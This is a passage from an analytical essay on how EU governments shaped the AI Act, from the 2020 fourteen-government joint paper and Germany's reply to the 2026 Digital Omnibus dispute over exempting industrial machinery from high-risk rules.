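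Judging risk by probability and severity was not new either. The EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance, which governs how authorities check products on sale, already defined risk in nearly the same way. The drafters could also have found these ideas in the work of Renda and colleagues, who described a voluntary framework in Singapore that uses the probability and severity of harm, and a German proposal for a five-level risk scale for every sector.

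The case for the paper's influence is stronger on the two-part test. In October 2020 the European Parliament supported an exhaustive list of high-risk sectors combined with high-risk uses, much like the White Paper. The Commission rejected that approach, as the fourteen governments had asked, but for a different reason. The governments had complained that the test would cover too much AI, while the Commission objected that broad sectors can overstate or understate risk. The paper may have influenced the decision, but the German proposal had already shown how to classify risk without sectors.

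The European Council, where the EU's heads of state or government meet, had more authority than a group of fourteen ministers. On 1 and 2 October 2020 it called for a clear determination of which AI should count as high-risk, though not necessarily a narrow one. The European Commission wrote that the European Council had "entrusted" it with the law, that Parliament had requested the law and that the consultation supported it. The Commission's account of the political background lists these institutions' statements, including the Presidency conclusions of 21 October, but not the joint paper. The two influences were not entirely separate, because Luxembourg's prime minister, Xavier Bettel, signed the paper and also sat in the European Council.

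Industry and many respondents to the consultation also wanted a narrow definition. About 42.5 percent of respondents supported limiting the new requirements to high-risk AI, while 30.6 percent had doubts. Among small and medium-sized companies, 51 percent were in favour and 21 percent against. According to the European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021), industry and public authorities agreed with the limit, while citizens and civil society were more likely to oppose it. vzbv (2020), the German federation of consumer organisations, wanted a law covering all AI applications. A law focused on high-risk AI would have had considerable support even without the fourteen governments' paper.

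The Regulatory Scrutiny Board probably influenced how the Commission justified its choices more than the paper did. The Commission's digital department submitted a draft impact assessment on 18 November 2020, less than six weeks after *Politico*'s report. The board discussed it on 16 December and gave a negative opinion. It wanted a clear definition of high-risk systems, reasons for the list, and an account of the options officials had considered and discarded. The published assessment contains all of these, including the reasons for rejecting a supplementary label. But the board did not ask for a narrower high-risk category or favour any particular option.

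Comparing the Commission's internal drafts from before and after October 2020 would test the paper's influence better than matching phrases, but it could still miss one plausible effect. In the paper, fourteen governments, enough to block the law if they voted together, told the Commission they would accept binding rules for AI as long as the high-risk category stayed small. This could have made officials more confident in a plan they already had, without changing its text.

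## How governments divided in 2020 and where they stand now

Germany was the largest member state that did not sign the joint paper. Its federal government had already replied to the Commission's White Paper. It broadly supported the Commission's plan but thought it would leave too many risky systems without specific rules. The reply is undated, but Global Government Forum's *Germany urges tightening of draft European AI regs* (2020) covered it on 1 July.

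It wanted a definition of AI that covered as many applications as possible. Denmark, replying in the same consultation, wanted to exclude statistical models.

The German government also wanted more than two levels of risk. It doubted that existing law was enough for AI below the White Paper's high-risk level, because the Commission itself had written that this law had gaps. This is a good argument, because if safety law does not cover software services, it does not cover the moderately risky ones either.

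Germany proposed grading AI systems by the severity and likelihood of the harm they could cause, with requirements to match each level. Applications that cannot cause harm would face no specific checks. The harms it listed included injury, financial loss, and damage to democratic processes, the environment and people's ability to take part in society. Like the fourteen governments, Germany gave no thresholds. It asked the Commission to work out the scheme with the member states.

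Germany wanted a register of high-risk AI systems and a duty to report accidents and other incidents involving them. It expected these requirements to heavily burden police and other security authorities, which it said use high-risk systems almost exclusively, so it suggested that one central body keep the register for them.

### Opposite complaints about the same test

Germany and the fourteen governments both criticised the Commission's two-part test for high-risk AI, which was based on sector and use. The fourteen thought it would classify too much AI as high-risk, while Germany thought it would miss dangerous uses outside the listed sectors. Germany cited the Commission's list of exceptions as evidence. If lawmakers need a separate exception to cover software that rejects job applicants, the test is probably too narrow.

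Germany's complaint fits a two-condition test better. But both complaints could be right about different systems, because the same test could miss the hiring filter and include a very reliable hospital tool.

On most other points the two sides were closer than this suggests.

| Point | Germany | The fourteen governments |
|---|---|---|
| Level of regulation | EU-wide rules | EU-wide rules |
| Existing law | Look for gaps, then add AI rules if necessary | Look for gaps, then add AI rules if necessary |
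| Measure of risk | Severity and probability | Impact and probability |
| AI below high risk | Possibly some binding rules | Existing law and soft law |
| Definition of AI | Broad but precise | Clear, with no agreed width |
| Voluntary label | Yes, with sanctions for misuse | Yes |

Germany's version of the label was fairly strict. Recognised bodies would award it, holders would have to renew it regularly, and public authorities would supervise it. With Germany and the fourteen signatories, 15 governments favoured a label. They represented about 70 percent of the EU's population, which is enough to pass a law in the Council. The final Act has no label, which suggests that it was not a high priority for many of these governments.

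The final Act resembles Germany's reply at least as much as it resembles the fourteen governments' paper. The Act includes a register and incident reporting, and it has more than two risk levels. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a guide last updated in October 2026, lists banned uses, high-risk uses, uses with transparency duties, and the rest. These similarities do not prove that either document influenced the Act.

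### A text that 26 governments accepted

On 21 October 2020, thirteen days after *Politico* reported on the joint paper, Germany, which held the Council presidency, issued conclusions on fundamental rights and AI. They help show how deep the split was. The Council of the EU's *Presidency conclusions* (2020) records that 26 delegations "supported, or did not object to" the whole text. The EU had 27 members, so at least thirteen of the fourteen signatories must have been among them.

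The remaining government, which the Council did not name, objected to the term "gender equality" because neither the EU treaties nor the Charter of Fundamental Rights uses the word "gender". Other governments refused to delete the term. This disagreement was not about how to regulate AI. It forced Germany to publish the text as conclusions of the Presidency rather than the Council, as Wahl (2020) explained in *German Council Presidency Conclusion on Fundamental Rights and AI*.

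In the text, the 26 governments accepted that AI systems must meet "specific requirements" and supported "proportionate and evidence-based requirements" for human oversight and transparency. They also accepted a passage on facial recognition, a subject the joint paper did not cover. The passage notes the debate about whether to ban such systems and calls for clear legal requirements before anyone uses them. Germany's reply to the White Paper has nearly the same passage, so at least thirteen of the fourteen governments accepted wording close to Germany's.

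This makes it hard to describe the two camps as for and against regulation. But the conclusions are weaker evidence of how broad each government wanted the high-risk category to be, because a government could accept every passage above and still want either a short or a long list of high-risk uses. The conclusions also involved different people. Experts on fundamental rights discussed them and Germany briefed justice ministers on them, while mostly digital and business ministers had signed the joint paper. Some governments may simply have had two ministries with different priorities.

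### How the signatories read the Commission's proposal

After the Commission published its proposal in April 2021, the signatories had to comment on specific articles, and their comments diverged. Denmark's comments of 3 November 2021, in the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), are the closest to the joint paper. Denmark supported a horizontal law, covering all sectors, and repeated that innovation and trustworthiness are "two sides of the same coin".

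Denmark's main request was a narrower definition of AI. The Commission's version would cover "common statistical systems" that had existed for decades, so Denmark proposed to add that an AI system operates with "a level of autonomy". It also wanted to exclude software that only applies fixed rules written by people, such as a program that grants a benefit to everyone below a certain income. The final definition mentions autonomy, although Denmark had taken the idea from the OECD and the Commission's expert group.

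A second Council of the EU document, also titled *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), collects comments from 17 governments, 12 of which had signed the joint paper. The Netherlands, like Denmark, feared that a broad definition, a long list of techniques and broad high-risk areas would together cause systems with minimal risk to be regulated. But it was also considering whether the people affected by AI had enough legal protection and whether the law needed further measures against the most harmful uses.

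The Czech Republic, by contrast, still doubted that the EU needed a horizontal law at all, because the Commission had not sufficiently proved that separate laws for each sector would fail. Belgium saw advantages in a single law but wanted it to allow for the particular needs of sectors such as law enforcement, and it suggested testing the proposal in practice. France concentrated on keeping AI available to its security services.

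Slovakia, which had not signed the paper, worried that the proposal was primarily about safety. It wanted equally effective tools to protect health and fundamental rights, and did not want to leave these rights to technical standards written by private bodies.

The joint paper obscured these differences by leaving the details open. All fourteen governments could ask for proportionate rules in 2020, but for Denmark that could mean a tighter definition, and for Czechia possibly no horizontal law.

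### Codes of conduct for foundation models

The next dispute was over foundation models, which the joint paper does not discuss. These are large AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, that developers can adapt to many different tasks. They fit badly into a law that regulates AI according to its use, because the same model can write a poem or rank job applicants.

In November 2023, near the end of the negotiations on the AI Act, France, Germany and Italy proposed in a joint non-paper that developers of foundation models regulate themselves through codes of conduct, while still accepting binding rules for risky applications. This followed naturally from the mix of binding rules and soft law that France had supported in the 2020 paper, but it was a bigger change for Germany. In 2020 Germany had doubted that existing law was enough even for AI below high risk, and now it wanted to rely on codes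 for some of the most capable systems.

The three governments got only part of what they wanted. The final Act has a binding chapter on what it calls general-purpose AI models. There is also a code of practice, which the Commission presents as a practical way to comply.

### From a pause to a fight over industrial AI

Denmark held the Council presidency in the second half of 2025, when several governments and many companies wanted to simplify EU digital law. Its digital minister, Caroline Stage Olsen, told Euronews (2025) that there were "no sacred cows" among these rules. Denmark also pressed for a pause in applying the AI Act.

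A pause had a practical justification. The European standards bodies had missed their April 2025 deadline for the Act's harmonised standards, and then a second one in August. Without the standards, companies would have to work out for themselves what the Act's general requirements meant for their products.

The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments to the Act, on 19 November 2025. The day before, according to European Newsroom, the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, and the French president, Emmanuel Macron, had called for less strict digital rules. Denmark wanted narrower changes, and wrote in comments printed in the Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026) that a "targeted extension of deadlines should remain the main objective".

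Ten other governments, including Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Poland, wanted more than new deadlines and asked the EU to clarify how the Act overlaps with machinery law, according to Digital Watch's *EU faces renewed pressure to ease industrial AI rules*.

This overlap depends on Annex I of the Act, which lists EU product laws in two sections. High-risk AI in products covered by Section A laws, such as those on toys and medical devices, must meet the requirements of both the AI Act and the product law. For products covered by Section B laws, such as those on civil aviation, most of the AI Act does not apply directly, and the EU has to write any AI requirements into the product law. Moving a law from Section A to Section B therefore takes its products out of most of the AI Act.

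The European Parliament wanted to move Section A's product laws to Section B. Merz wanted a similar result, and told an industrial fair in Hanover on 19 April 2026 that he would push to exempt industrial AI from the Act's "straightjacket" where possible (Reuters, *Germany's Merz says industrial AI needs less stringent EU regulation*, 2026). But most governments opposed moving AI rules into sectoral laws, according to Bertuzzi's *EU countries take position on AI Act changes ahead of crunch-time negotiation* (2026).

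### "Simplification Without Deregulation"

Denmark, Slovenia and Spain argued against the transfer in an undated non-paper, *Simplification Without Deregulation*. They asked the Presidency to uphold the Council's negotiating mandate, which the Council adopted on 13 March 2026, according to a timeline on Mondaq. Negotiators settled the question on 7 May, so the three governments almost certainly wrote the paper between those dates.

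Their main argument was that the transfer would remove obligations without replacing them. Section B lacks the Act's duties on quality management, registration, incident reporting and monitoring after sale. Suppose a factory robot uses a camera and AI to stop when a person comes near. Machinery law requires the robot to be safe, but the AI Act also requires its developer to manage the training data, which might mean checking that the images include people who are crouching or wearing dark clothes.

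The three governments also opposed a proposed clause under which a company would satisfy the AI Act whenever a sectoral law pursued "the same objectives". Two laws can both aim at product safety but have very different requirements. The governments compared the AI Act's quality management rules with those in the Machinery Regulation, which has no specific rules on data governance and requires a register of complaints instead of the full monitoring system required by the Act.

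This comparison supports their point, but it leaves out human oversight and protection against adversarial attacks, which they had promised to cover. They also did not show how many accidents the extra duties would prevent. A robot maker could reply that a robot's safety does not depend on which law its engineers followed.

Their argument about standards is harder to answer. The EU had delayed the high-risk rules partly because the common standards were late, and moving products into separate laws could require new standards for each sector and so cause more delays. The governments preferred to let companies apply once for a single assessment under both laws, with joint guidelines and standards that connect the two.

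### How the talks ended

The talks on 28 April failed after 12 hours, according to Reuters' *EU countries, lawmakers fail to reach deal on watered-down AI rules* (2026). IAPP's *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms* reports that disagreement over the transfer prevented a deal.

Negotiators reached a compromise early on 7 May. It removed machinery from the direct scope of the AI Act where the Act overlaps with the Machinery Regulation, and the Commission can add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI under that regulation. According to Bracy, in *EU agrees to amend AI Act, clarifies overlap with machinery rules*, the Commission will deal with overlaps in other sectors, including medical devices and toys, through implementing acts, which are detailed rules for applying a law.

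Germany thus won an exemption for machinery, one of its most important industries, while Denmark, Slovenia and Spain kept the other product laws in Section A. EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) welcomed the decision to keep those laws there but called the machinery exemption "a dangerous carve-out". The DIGITALEUROPE association, by contrast, complained that makers of medical devices would still face overlapping obligations.

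The Council gave its final approval on 29 June, as reported in EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The amendments took effect on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, six days before the high-risk rules would have started to apply. The European Parliament's guide gives these dates:

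| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans, for example on certain kinds of social scoring |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, except those for high-risk AI |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans, and transparency duties for some AI systems that generate content and were already on the market |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for listed high-risk uses, such as recruitment |
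| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products |

As of December 2026, more than six years after the joint paper, companies therefore do not yet have to meet the high-risk requirements whose scope the governments debated. The delay is 16 months for the listed uses and one year for products. Few standards are available so far, and the first, on quality management, came out in October 2026.

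### Who changed their mind

Germany changed the most. In 2020 it wanted a register and incident reports for high-risk AI, but in 2026 it supported exemptions that would remove such duties for industrial products. Part of this later position was already in its reply to the White Paper, which said that existing laws should continue to govern whatever they covered and that products with an approval procedure should keep using it.

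Germany also had a different chancellor by 2026, and its government was divided. Lawmakers from the Social Democrats, Merz's coalition partner, urged German members of the European Parliament to oppose changes that would weaken the Act, according to CADE's *German coalition split emerges over proposed changes to EU AI rules*. The Social Democrats were also in government in 2020, so the change in Germany's position partly reflects who led the coalition.

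Denmark went from leading the campaign for soft law in 2020 to defending the AI Act in 2026, mostly because the question had changed. In 2020 governments were arguing about how many systems should be high-risk, and in 2026 about whether systems already in that category should be exempt from the common rules. A government can consistently want a small category and the same rules for everything in it. Denmark did become less worried about overlapping rules, however. In 2020 it warned that medical software might need two approvals, but in 2026 it resisted governments that used the same kind of argument to seek exemptions.

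Spain, Ireland and Finland all signed the 2020 joint paper. Spain has since moved further towards binding rules, and proposed a new ban on certain AI systems during the Omnibus talks. Ireland supported bans on AI that generates child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. Finland did not want new bans in the Omnibus because they could delay it. The final law includes both the bans Ireland supported, which apply from 2 December 2026, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

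France has more consistently favoured lighter rules, from the joint paper to the 2023 proposal on foundation models and Macron's appeal in 2025. Slovenia did not sign the 2020 paper, but it may not have disagreed with it, so its signature beside Denmark's in 2026 is not evidence that it changed its mind.
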